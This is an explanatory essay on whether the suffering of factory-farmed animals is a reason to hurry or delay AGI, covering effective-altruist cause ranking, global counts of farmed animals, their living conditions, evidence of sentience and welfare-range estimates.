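# Factory farming and the timing of AGI: does animal suffering justify hurrying or delaying it?

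## What is the question, and who is asking it?

Factory farming is the raising of animals indoors or at high density, by producers who choose feed, breeding and housing to lower the cost of their output. Farmers have bred livestock to suit themselves for thousands of years, but according to Breakthrough Journal's *Farm Animal Utopia*, change became extremely rapid in the United States from the mid-twentieth century, as producers used advances in feed, genetics and confinement to get more meat, milk and eggs from their animals. This often harmed the animals' welfare. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subject of a separate debate, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

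If AGI could end factory farming, the suffering of farmed animals looks like a reason to want AGI soon. But if AGI could entrench factory farming or kill everything alive, the same suffering looks like a reason to want it later, after someone has made it likely that animals will benefit.

### The terms

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Animals without it cannot suffer, so the argument depends on farmed animals being sentient. Most people in this debate assume that chickens and pigs are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, does not, and readers dispute his reasons in the comments under *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, an essay from within the AI safety community.

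Writers use several terms for powerful AI. Max Taylor (2025), in *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?*, uses "AGI" much as above, for AI that equals or beats humans at most intellectual tasks. "Transformative AI" is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Jamie Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, uses the term for systems so broadly skilled that their use would drastically alter economies, politics and social life worldwide. "Superintelligence" is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task.

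Writers use these terms interchangeably, but the differences matter. Cheaper meat substitutes might need only a great deal of AI-assisted biology, whereas scenarios in which all life ends usually involve superintelligence. *The future will be weirder than that*, a forum essay addressed to animal advocates, predicts that superintelligence will follow shortly after AGI on the current course. If that is right, there may be hardly any period in which AGI changes farming but not the rest of society.

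An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals or values its makers meant it to have. Those goals need not include animal welfare, so an AI aligned with a company that sells cheap chicken would help the company do that. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. Because the definition covers only humans, an existential catastrophe might or might not wipe out other species too.

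### How effective altruists rank problems

Much of the discussion takes place among effective altruists, people who try to work out from evidence and argument where a given amount of money or work does the most good. They divide the world's problems into "cause areas", broad fields such as global health, farmed animal welfare or AI safety, which compete for the same donors and careers. To rank a cause area they apply three tests. Scale is how much good would come of solving the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem gets already, and tractability is how far extra resources would go towards solving it. In the usual formal version the three multiply:

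(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The first factor is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good that one more dollar does.

Factory farming scores well on scale, neglectedness and tractability. In *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that more than 23 billion animals live on factory farms. His guest, Lewis Bollard, then ran the farm animal welfare programme at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Bollard guesses that investors put less than $10 million of venture capital a year into technology that would make existing farms more humane, which is very little for a problem of this size. As an example of tractability,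 he cites machines that detect a chick's sex inside the egg, so that hatcheries need not kill newly hatched males. He estimates that about $10 million of public and philanthropic money got that technology started, and that it has since spared about 200 million chicks.

Speeding up AGI, by contrast, is not a neglected cause for donors. Patel says hundreds of billions of dollars a year go into trying to replicate human intelligence, so a million from an animal charity would hardly change when AGI arrives. Even an advocate who wanted AGI sooner would therefore have little reason to donate towards it. The timing question matters more for what advocates say about regulation, which careers they recommend, and whether they join or oppose campaigns for a pause.

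### The simple argument and where it can fail

Set out in steps, the argument for hurrying is short:

1. Factory farming causes suffering on a vast scale.
2. AGI would end factory farming.
3. Each year of waiting for AGI adds another year of that suffering.
4. Therefore AGI should come sooner.

Bollard says that the number of factory-farmed animals grows by about 2% a year, so on present trends each year of waiting would harm slightly more animals than the one before. But if AGI would end factory farming whenever it came, bringing it forward by a year would prevent only one year of it. The argument for hurrying AGI also depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else of comparable importance changes when AGI comes early.

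People disagree most about the second premise, because AGI may not end factory farming. The usual argument is that AI would end it by making cultivated meat viable, which producers grow from animal cells without raising and killing an animal. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, gave an 80% chance that AI leads to cultivated meat and a 70% chance that the meat would then displace factory farms, for a combined chance of 56%. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a reply to him, accepts the 80% as reasonable but gives only a 40% chance that animal-free methods would then supply most meat, which lowers the combined chance to 32%. Its author calls the forecast "very vibesy", and all of these figures are individual guesses. They also assume that humans as we know them continue to exist.

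*The future will be weirder than that* rejects the whole exercise, arguing that society would change so radically that no plausible future contains both transformative AI and factory farms. Bollard is more doubtful. In his newsletter essay *What could AI mean for animals?* he points out that humanity is already rich enough to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to, which is some reason to think that better tools won't end it on their own. Such doubts weaken the case for hurrying AGI but don't defeat it. If the 32% estimate is right, bringing AGI forward by a year would still prevent, on average, about a third of a year of factory farming.

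The argument can be reversed only if AGI could make things worse for animals. Harris's list of possible outcomes for animals includes cheap cultivated meat, but also more intensive and longer-lasting factory farming, the spread of ecosystems in which wild animals suffer, and extinction. Masterson, in *What success looks like for animals*, mentions the loss of the biosphere and the "lock-in" of values hostile to animals, meaning that those values become fixed for a very long time. *The future will be weirder than that* predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out all life on earth.

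The extinction of all life is a difficult case because it would also end factory farming. Whether it would be bad for animals depends on how much good and bad their lives contain, on farms and in the wild, and on what a better AGI might have done for them.

Hurrying could also change the outcome, though the simple argument assumes that an early AGI would be the same as a later one. A faster schedule leaves less time to solve alignment and to persuade whoever will control AGI that animals matter. Taylor thinks the outcome depends heavily on who those people are, and that an AGI's starting values could have dramatic consequences for billions of animals before anyone can correct course. How animal farming ends might also matter. *Longtermism and animal farming trajectories* warns that waiting for technology to end it may set a dangerous precedent for moral problems that technology cannot solve,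 and suggests that a change driven by people's values would carry over better to wild animals and any sentient machines.

Haste could in principle improve the odds that AGI treats animals well, rather than worsen them. If public concern for animals were to decline over the coming decades, a later AGI would learn its values from a society that cares less about them. Bringing AGI forward by a year prevents at most a year of factory farming, while a change in the odds of good treatment, in either direction, would affect everything that happens after AGI. Even a small change might therefore outweigh the year of farming prevented, but nobody has measured how much haste changes the odds.

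### Waiting, hurrying and delaying

People often confuse three claims about different things. One, about effort, is that AGI will solve the problem, so nobody needs to work on it now. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* reports that its author often hears that AI will take care of cultivated meat, so farmed animals are no worry as long as AI does not kill everyone. Patel opened his interview with Bollard by asking whether the work was a stopgap until AI solved the problem.

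The case for waiting is weak even if its premise is true. If AGI is ten years away, only people who act before then can help the animals on farms in the meantime. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, a response to the interview, makes this point by arguing that ending factory farming even a day sooner is good. It also questions the premise, predicting that AI will follow the path of nuclear power, a useful technology that governments held back after a few accidents. Even if AI did make cultivated meat cheap, someone would still have to win over regulators, restaurants and shoppers.

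Harris argues that advocates who think nobody can predict or influence what advanced AI will do should ignore any effects their work might have after it arrives. They should choose work that gets results quickly, such as helping shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter, over legislation that takes years. They would then have reason to change their plans and work harder now. Taylor is more hopeful that people can influence AI, and argues that advocates shouldn't wait until AGI exists to lobby for animals.

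To argue for hurrying is to argue that AGI should arrive earlier than it otherwise would, for the animals' sake. Explicit calls for this are rare in print. Harris and Taylor both think AGI may come soon and ask how advocates should prepare, but neither asks for it to come sooner. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* expresses a wish to see AI transform the material and biological sciences, but out of general enthusiasm for technology and without expecting it to happen. The more familiar complaints about delay are about human losses, such as medical advances that come too late for people now alive.

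Few people defend hurrying AGI for the sake of animals, but the argument is worth answering. Anyone who believes that AGI will end factory farming, and that factory farming is among the worst things in the world, could easily conclude that we should hurry.

Those who favour delay want AGI to come later, once it is likely to be good for animals. They can still accept that AGI would end factory farming, as *The future will be weirder than that* does. In a reply to comments, its author says that campaigning for an AI pause is probably the best thing animal advocates can do, but is not very confident of this. The reasoning is that alignment is still a long way off, and that if an aligned superintelligence would care about animals by default, advocates should try to make alignment more likely.

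This is a case for delay until AI is aligned. A stricter version would delay AGI until the people who build or control it also give weight to animals. That could take much longer, and progress on alignment alone would not achieve it.

### Who takes part

Animal advocates write much of this literature, mostly for one another in forum posts and newsletters. Some have since changed fields. Harris, for example, spent years in paid work on farmed animals before shifting towards AI safety and the welfare of AI systems.

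AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, tend to see the matter differently. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that, for people who take superintelligence and the far future seriously, the AI safety community already is the animal welfare community. It rates the risk of factory farming in the far future as very low and presents wild animals as the greater concern, because people might plant nature reserves across the universe without thinking about what lives in them. One commenter disagrees, saying that safety researchers rarely discuss publicly what alignment means for animals, and often dismiss the subject by reasoning that an aligned AI will care about animals because some humans do.

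A commenter under *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* sees the same split among effective altruists and suggests reasons for it. Advocates may be biased towards thinking that their work still matters, but they have also seen first-hand how strongly people prefer conventional meat. People on the other side may be too sure of a strange future in which the issue disappears. The EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, hosted a week of debate in March 2026 on whether an AGI that goes well for humans would also go well for animals.

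The philosophers Peter Singer, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo appear in a documentary by the nonprofit Animal Ethics. According to Plant Based News' *AI And Animals*, the documentary argues that AI could either revolutionise conditions for farmed animals or bring about a "factory farming 2.0".

Animal advocacy and AI overlap most directly in their funders. Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026), an open letter to the AI industry and to effective altruists, quotes Bollard, who wrote in his August 2026 newsletter that people newly rich from AI had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals, and that many planned to give much more. Animal groups deciding what to say about a pause may therefore come to depend on people whose fortunes a pause could reduce, though this doesn't show that any donor wants AGI hurried.

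## How many animals are farmed, and how do they live?

Writers count farmed animals either by how many die in a year or by how many are alive at one moment. The number alive is more useful for estimating how much animals would suffer during a delay to AGI, because it accounts for how long they live. A chicken killed at six weeks has less time to suffer than a dairy cow that lives for several years. If 10 billion chickens are alive on an average day, each year of delay includes 10 billion chicken-years of farming, however many chickens are killed that year.

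### Land animals

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) gives a total of 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, compiles these statistics each year from figures that the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) collects from national governments. The total was about 1.85% higher than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The exact growth rate is a little uncertain because the 2025 edition gave 85.4 billion for 2023, which would make the rise nearly 2.9%. The 2023 figure has presumably been revised upwards since.

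Chickens make up most of the total, with about 76 billion raised for meat in 2023. Ducks come second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined. Green Queen, a food industry news site, lists FAO figures for 2021 of about 1.4 billion pigs, 626 million turkeys, 600 million sheep, 495 million goats and 322 million cattle. The FAO total leaves out some deaths. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* mentions one such group, the male chicks that egg producers kill. Bollard puts their number at about 8 billion a year.

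Estimates of how many chickens are alive at once differ widely. Asterisk's *Yes, Shrimp Matter*, a magazine article, gives 33 billion. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, estimates 10.1 billion meat chickens, and adding the 6 or 7 billion laying hens in industry counts from around 2013 brings the total to about 16 or 17 billion. Part of the gap may arise because Rethink Priorities multiplied the number of chickens slaughtered by the lifespan of American chickens. If farmers elsewhere keep their birds for longer, more are alive at once than it estimated.

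### Fish, shrimp and insects

Governments report farmed fish to the FAO by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) searched the internet for the weights at which farmers slaughter each species, then divided each country's tonnage by the lowest and highest plausible weights. For example, most barramundi sold in Asia weigh between 500 and 900 grams, so a tonne could contain about 1,100 to 2,000 fish.

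The researchers found usable weights for 91 species, which made up 81% of the tonnage, and used figures for related fish for the rest. They estimated a total of 78 to 171 billion fish for 2019, with a midpoint of 124 billion. Fishcount, a project run by two of the researchers, has since estimated the 2022 total at 133 billion, with a range of 86 to 181 billion. These totals include only fish killed for food, not those that die earlier on the farm.

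Many farmed fish live for more than a year, so more may be alive at one time than die in a year. Rethink Priorities estimates that 223 billion are alive at any time, while an older Fishcount estimate, based on 2015 data, was 73 to 180 billion. Rethink Priorities had no specific figures for age at harvest or deaths on the farm for 92% of species, which account for only 22% of production, so it used the median for the other species.

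Shrimp are smaller, so the same tonnage contains far more animals. Rethink Priorities estimates that 440 billion are killed on farms each year and that 230 billion are alive on farms at any time. Fishcount estimates that 630 billion farmed crustaceans of all kinds, including crabs and crayfish, were killed in 2022, with a range of 310 to 950 billion.

Insect numbers are the least certain. Rethink Priorities counts only black soldier fly larvae and mealworms, the species that have attracted most of the investment, and estimates that farms kill 472 billion of them a year, with a range of 51 billion to 2.6 trillion. An earlier Rethink Priorities report, *Insects raised for food and feed*, put the total for all farmed insects at 1 to 1.2 trillion a year. Estimates for mealworms alone differ tenfold, from about 300 billion to over 3 trillion. Because a larva weighs very little, a small error in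 its estimated weight or in a company's reported output changes the count by billions.

| Animals | Killed in a year | Alive at one time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | 76 billion | 10 billion | Rethink Priorities |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion | 779 million | Green Queen; Asterisk |
| Cattle | 322 million | 1.55 billion | Green Queen; Asterisk |
| Farmed fish | 133 billion (86–181) | 223 billion (180–265) | Fishcount; Rethink Priorities |
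| Farmed shrimp | 440 billion (300–620) | 230 billion (150–370) | Rethink Priorities |
| Farmed insects (two groups) | 472 billion (51–2,600) | 38 billion (4–255) | Rethink Priorities |

The ranges in the table have different meanings. Fishcount's low figures assume the heaviest plausible fish and its high figures assume the lightest, while Rethink Priorities gives intervals that it thinks are 90% likely to contain the true number. Rethink Priorities warns that its intervals leave out some sources of error, and it is more confident in the order of the groups (more shrimp than fish, more fish than chickens) than in any single number.

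### More than all the humans who have ever lived?

People kill fewer land animals in a year than the number of humans who have ever lived, which Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) puts at about 108 billion. Advocates often say that people kill more animals than that each year, but the 2024 total for land animals is 87.9 billion, and adding the 8 billion male chicks brings it to about 96 billion. If the total without the chicks keeps growing by 1.85% a year, it will pass 108 billion in the mid-2030s.

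The claim is true even on the lowest estimate if it includes farmed fish, since 86 billion fish and 88 billion land animals make 174 billion. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore say that it includes fish. Farmed shrimp alone are about four times the human total. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) gives a figure of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild-caught fish a year, but these fish don't live on farms.

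### What share live on factory farms?

No government counts factory farms, so researchers in the United States use "concentrated animal feeding operation", a legal term for a farm that confines more than a set number of animals for at least 45 days a year. Anthis (2024) estimates that 99% of American farmed animals live on such farms, including more than 99.9% of meat chickens, 98.6% of pigs and 74.9% of cattle. The figures appear in *US Factory Farming Estimates*, published by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social change.

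Anthis took the number of animals on farms of each size from the 2022 agricultural census. He had no data on which small and medium farms meet the legal definition, so he guessed that all medium and large farms qualify, along with the bigger small ones. According to the spreadsheet behind the estimate, farms that sell at least 100,000 birds a year produce 99.6% of the country's meat chickens, so even a much stricter cutoff would leave the result for chickens almost unchanged. But raising the cutoff for cattle from 188 animals to 500 would lower the share of cattle on qualifying farms from about 75% to 58%.

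The world estimate is much weaker, because it depends on an unexplained source and several guesses. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, Anthis and Anthis (2019) estimated that 74% of farmed land animals were in factory farms, or about 23 billion of the 31 billion they thought were alive. They started from shares that the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, had published in 2012 without explaining its method: 72% of poultry, 55% of pork and 43% of eggs. They decided that the egg figure was probably a typing error and replaced it with 97.5%, from an industry survey of hens in cages and barns. They also assumed that factory farms had supplied 80% of the growth in most species since 2012. They disclosed all of this in their published working.

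Adding fish raises the world share to 94%. That figure depends largely on one assumption, because fish outnumber all other animals in Anthis and Anthis's count, and they suspect that nearly all farmed fish live in factory conditions. Our World in Data still considers three-quarters a reasonable figure for land animals, since it would expect the world share to be lower than the American one. It also points out that the legal definition sets no limit on crowding, so a barn for 500 cows counts the same whether it covers 500 or 2,000 square metres. There is good evidence that most farmed animals live on factory farms, but the 74% and 94% estimates are too uncertain to rely on to within a few percentage points.

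### How they live

**Meat chickens.** Breeders have selected these birds, known as broilers, for fast growth, large breasts and efficient conversion of grain into meat. Bollard told Patel that many collapse under their own weight or develop heart problems as a result. Crowding can be profitable even when it kills birds, because a farmer who puts twice as many into a barn and loses an extra tenth of them still sells far more chickens. Most broilers die within two months of hatching. At many large slaughterhouses, workers hang them upside down by the legs on a moving line, which drags their heads through electrified water to stun them before a blade cuts their throats. According to Bollard, Danish producers have already switched to sturdier breeds, which cost slightly more to raise.

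**Laying hens.** The industry breeds a separate kind of chicken for eggs. The males don't lay and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries grind or suffocate them on their first day. Producers often trim the females' beaks to limit injuries from pecking. In 2012 and 2013, about 90% of hens in the member countries of the International Egg Commission, a trade body, lived in cages. A caged hen cannot walk far, dust-bathe or use a proper nest, and she stays there until her laying declines and the farmer sends her to slaughter. The share of hens in cages is probably lower now, because supermarkets and restaurants have since promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. McDonald's has stopped buying them in the United States, which Bollard says keeps 7 million hens a year out of cages.

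Bollard describes the treatment of farmed pigs as a series of fixes for problems the industry created. Producers moved pigs indoors and bred them to grow faster, which also made them more aggressive. Bored pigs bit each other's tails, so farmers cut the tails off. When that failed, they clipped the pigs' teeth, and then put breeding sows in crates to separate them from other pigs. A standard crate is too narrow for a sow to turn around in. Farmers also rely on antibiotics and other drugs, and often castrate male piglets without pain relief.

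Mood and colleagues list disease, lice, aggression, rough handling and periods without food among the problems on fish farms. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or icy water without being stunned first. Automatic stunning machines have suitable settings only for species that make up 20 to 24% of farmed fish. About 70% of farmed fish have no legal protection at slaughter, and fewer than 1% have slaughter protections written specifically for fish.

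About half of farmed shrimp, around 1.2 billion a day, die before they reach slaughter age, according to Rethink Priorities' *Pre-slaughter mortality of farmed shrimp*. More die as larvae than at any other stage of life, and nobody knows whether larvae can suffer, so the figure may overstate the harm. Hatcheries often cut or crush one of a female's eyestalks to make her breed, but breeding females are a small fraction of all shrimp.

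Conditions on insect farms are harder to judge because little research exists on what the animals need. The Vox article *Humans are on pace to slaughter 6 trillion animals per year* describes larvae packed into trays until producers freeze, cook, shred or suffocate them at a few weeks old. Crowding may be natural for some larvae, but it can lead to disease and cannibalism among mealworms.

Laws against cruelty do not guarantee better conditions. Hung (2026), in *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)*, cites figures on enforcement in England from the Animal Law Foundation, a British charity. Inspectors visited fewer than 2.5% of farms in 2024 and found 19% of those in breach of welfare law. Fewer than 1% of violations led to prosecution.

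### Counting hours of pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, tries to measure how much worse a cage is than a barn by estimating the hours animals spend in pain in each. It sorts pain into four intensities. Annoying pain is noticeable, but the animal can ignore it most of the time. Hurtful pain interferes with normal activity, though the animal can still eat, explore and attend to other things. Disabling pain takes up most of the animal's attention, so it can enjoy little else. Excruciating pain is unbearable even briefly.

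For each injury, disease or deprivation, the researchers estimate how many animals suffer it, how long each phase lasts, and how likely the pain in that phase is to be of each intensity. They infer the intensities from behaviour, physiology and the effects of painkillers. The calculation for one phase of one problem is

hours at an intensity = share of animals affected × hours the phase lasts × probability of that intensity

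As an invented example, suppose half of all hens break a bone, the worst phase lasts 100 hours, and the pain in that phase has a 30% chance of being disabling. Fractures then add 0.5 × 100 × 0.3 = 15 hours of disabling pain to the average hen's life. The researchers repeat this calculation for every phase of every problem and add up the results.

According to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*, research suggests that hens spend substantially less time in pain in cage-free housing than in cages. The page also concludes that using slower-growing breeds would reduce meat chickens' suffering.

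The most serious objection is that nobody can observe an animal's pain directly. The researchers publish their evidence, so others can check it, but whether to class the pain of a fracture as hurtful or disabling is a judgement that another team might make differently. In the invented example, raising the probability from 30% to 60% doubles the result.

The method also doesn't specify how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain. This doesn't matter if one way of keeping animals causes less pain than another at every intensity. It could matter for slower-growing chickens, which live longer and so have more time for mild pain, even if they spend much less time in severe pain. Hours of pain alone also can't show whether an animal's life contains more bad than good, because they leave out whatever the animal enjoys. And an hour of disabling pain may not be equally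 bad for a hen, a shrimp and a human, because their capacities for experience may differ.

Despite these faults, the method is useful for comparing two ways of keeping the same species. It is much less reliable for estimating the total suffering on all the world's farms, the figure a calculation about the timing of AGI would ideally use.

### How fast the numbers are growing

The number of farmed fish killed each year rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019. The tonnage rose only 6.5-fold, so the average farmed fish got smaller. Asia accounted for 88% of the extra tonnage, and China alone for nearly half. Production in Africa grew 29-fold, from a very low base. Slaughter of land animals has risen for 60 years, though Faunalytics notes that the yearly percentage increases are tending to shrink.

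The number of animals killed for meat is growing because there are more people every year and people buy more meat as they get richer. Switching from beef to chicken also greatly increases the number killed, even if people eat no more meat, because it takes well over a hundred chickens to produce as much meat as one cow. Chicken slaughter per person is rising slightly on every continent except Africa, where it is flat and the total is growing mainly because of population growth. Slaughter per person could rise quickly in Africa if incomes rise.

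Rethink Priorities predicts that 87 billion meat chickens, 155 billion fish and 763 billion shrimp will be killed in 2033. The total is about a trillion animals, up from roughly 650 billion in the latest data it had. The forecast mostly applies the growth in tonnage that the FAO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development expect. These agencies also expect pasture to shrink in many regions, which Rethink Priorities takes as a sign that factory farming will spread. That inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

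Any figure for 2050 is an extrapolation. If the number of land animals slaughtered each year kept growing by 1.85% annually, it would reach about 142 billion in 2050. That is probably too high, because growth has been slowing.

Farmed insects could far outnumber all these animals. The same forecast puts the number killed on farms in 2033 at 4.9 trillion, about ten times its recent estimate, with a range of 1.8 to 17.3 trillion. But this depends on an industry in trouble. According to Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming*, companies that had received 37% of the investment have failed or are struggling, and new investment has stopped growing. Its median projection for 2030 is still 293 billion insects alive at any time, more than all the farmed fish alive today. Someone who thinks insects can suffer might therefore expect a year of delay in the 2030s to allow several times as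 much suffering as a year of delay now, while someone who counts only chickens and pigs would expect it to allow slightly more.

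## How much does their suffering count?

The number of farmed animals matters to whether we should hurry or delay AGI only if the animals can suffer. How much it matters depends on how intensely they suffer and how much weight their suffering deserves compared with a human's. Scientists can gather evidence about whether animals suffer, and some evidence about how intensely. How much weight the suffering deserves is a moral question, and people who agree on all the science still disagree about it.

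### Which farmed animals can suffer?

A group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024, and more than 500 have signed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, it declares "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to mammals and birds. It claims only "a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in fish, other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and shrimp.

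Researchers can't ask an animal what it feels, so they look for behaviour that goes along with conscious experience in humans. Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, three philosophers who organised the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, explain the reasoning in an essay quoted by York University. They argue that if an animal behaves as a person would, and conscious experience best explains the person's behaviour, then the behaviour is evidence of experience in the animal too. *Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and colleagues, 2024) compares such behaviour to the symptoms of a disease, which make it more likely that a patient has the disease without proving it.

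Bollard told Patel about a study from the 1990s in which researchers taught meat chickens to pick out feed containing a painkiller. The chickens kept choosing it, which suggests that they were in chronic pain. Another team trained crows to signal with their heads whether they had seen a light. The crows sometimes got it wrong when the light was dim. Activity in one part of the brain matched what the crow reported, whether or not there had been a light, so that part seems to track what the bird experiences.

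The evidence for fish sentience has grown. Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026) report in *Fish welfare in a changing world* that fish brains share their basic plan with those of other vertebrates. Fish also have a region that probably corresponds to the hippocampus, which mammals use for memory. Damage to this region stops a fish from navigating by a mental map. Some theories link this kind of memory to awareness, but having a mental map doesn't show that fish feel pain. The 17 authors don't all interpret the evidence the same way, though they all agree that fish welfare is important.

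There is much less evidence about shrimp. *A review of behavioral testing in decapod shrimp (Caridea) and prawns (Dendrobranchiata)* (Campbell and Lee, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that the evidence for decapods comes from larger species such as lobsters, crayfish and crabs. Shore crabs, for instance, weigh their dislike of bright light against their memory of an electric shock, and their choice depends on how strong the light and the shock were. Few people have run such tests on shrimp. The whiteleg shrimp, one of the two main farmed species, avoids water high in copper, but an animal could do that without feeling anything.

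The British Parliament recognised decapods as sentient in 2022, after a review of more than 300 studies. Scientists still disagree about how to interpret those studies, according to *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*. Elwood, who has tested crabs for pain for many years, writes in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare* (2025) that we cannot know whether crustaceans feel pain, only that it is possible. He adds that the usual ways of treating them remain legal under the new law.

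The newest evidence concerns insects. According to Smithsonian Magazine, researchers touched one antenna of each of 80 crickets for five seconds with a soldering iron at 149°F (65°C), hot enough to hurt but not to do lasting damage. In other trials they touched the antenna without heat, or left it alone. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reports that the crickets were more likely to groom the heated antenna, and groomed it for longer. ScienceAlert reports that, by the researchers' count, crickets now meet five of eight criteria for pain. But *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* notes that most experiments use fruit flies, and that there are few data on the black soldier flies and mealworms that farmers raise in the largest numbers.

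The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* objects that the declaration treats flexible behaviour as a sign of experience, when such behaviour can occur without it. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can avoid obstacles there and guess what objects are. The essay's author would like to believe that mammals and birds are probably conscious, but considers the findings far from definitive and denies that anyone can yet measure consciousness reliably. Ben-Yami, a philosopher, criticises the declaration for the opposite reason. He thinks it is obvious that animals see, hear and have sensations, so no declaration was needed.

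The blindsight objection is strongest where the evidence is a single kind of reaction, as with the shrimp and the copper. It is weaker against the case for mammals and birds, which rests on many kinds of evidence. Some theories would still exclude most farmed animals. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey links consciousness to warm blood, and if he is right, fish, shrimp and insects do not suffer.

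### Measuring how much an animal can feel

A sentient animal might still feel less than a human. A species' welfare range is the distance between the best and worst experiences its members can have, usually stated as a fraction of the human range. Rethink Priorities has estimated it for 11 farmed species. The estimates assume hedonism, the view that only good and bad feelings make a life go well or badly. They also assume unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

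The researchers began with theories of what feelings are for. Pleasure and pain may help an animal to learn, to compare very different options, or to notice what matters to it. An animal that does more of these things might have more intense feelings. The researchers searched the scientific literature for evidence of over 100 traits, or proxies, that might indicate such abilities. These include parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward. For most proxies, they recorded whether a species probably had the trait or probably lacked it, or that nobody knew.

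They then built several models for turning the proxies into a welfare range, because nobody knows which traits matter most. They left some out of the final estimate, including one that critics could have called biased in favour of animals and another that had too many gaps in its data. They combined the rest by simulation, in which a computer draws values at random from each model many times and records the spread of results.

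The team then adjusted the results for the possibility that some animals have more moments of experience per second than humans do. A rough test is how fast a light must flicker before the animal sees it as steady. The team gave only a 40% chance that this tracks the speed of experience, so they made only a partial adjustment. They also adjusted for the chance that the species is sentient at all. The technical document *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* puts the average probability at 93% for pigs, 88% for chickens and 45% for salmon.

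| Species | Low (5th percentile) | Median | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

The intervals are so wide that a chicken's welfare range could be anywhere from a five-hundredth of a human's to nearly as large. The low figures for pigs and chickens come from a model that counts neurons. Without it, the low figure for pigs rises from 0.005 to 0.20. Some high figures exceed 1, the human value, because one model is based on the assumption that a simpler mind has less going on to dilute a pain.

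The chicken's median of 0.332 means that a chicken's best and worst experiences are about a third as intense as a human's, after a discount for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, and it doesn't measure how an average chicken feels on an average day. It also leaves out lifespan. When lifespan is included, an animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for ten years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for eighty.

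There are good reasons to suspect that the medians are too high. One is that scientists rarely publish findings that an animal lacks a trait. Rethink Priorities accepts this objection and thinks it might justify a discount of 25 to 50%, but not 90%. The scoring also ignores degree, so a chicken and a human get the same mark for caring for their young. Some of the results look wrong even to the researchers, who find it implausible that bees (0.071) outrank salmon but had no principled way to correct it. They call the estimates placeholders. Still, a comparison between species needs some figure, and leaving fish out would amount to giving their suffering a weight of zero.

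### From chickens to human suffering

To compare farmed animals with humans, multiply four things:

animals × years each one lives × share of the worst possible state × welfare range

The result is in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which health economists use to measure years of healthy human life lost. Expressing the result in DALYs works only if a human's worst state is as far below neutral as good health is above it, and if the same is true of the animal.

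Take the roughly 10 billion chicken-years that meat chickens live through each year. Suppose that the average chicken lives a quarter of the way down from neutral to the worst state it can experience. This is an invented figure, and anyone who has read about the birds' legs and hearts might well choose a higher one. With the median welfare range the sum is

10 billion × 0.25 × 0.332 = 830 million DALYs a year

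This is as bad as 3.3 billion people, about 40% of humanity, spending the whole year a quarter of the way down to the worst state a human can experience.

The same calculation, with the same made-up figure of one quarter, gives about 100 million DALYs for pigs, 1.8 billion for shrimp, and 3 to 5 billion for fish, depending on whether the average farmed fish is more like a salmon or a carp. On these median estimates, fish and shrimp suffer far more in total than chickens and pigs. But the low estimates for both fish and shrimp are zero, and the high estimate for shrimp is 66 billion, so this ranking could easily be wrong.

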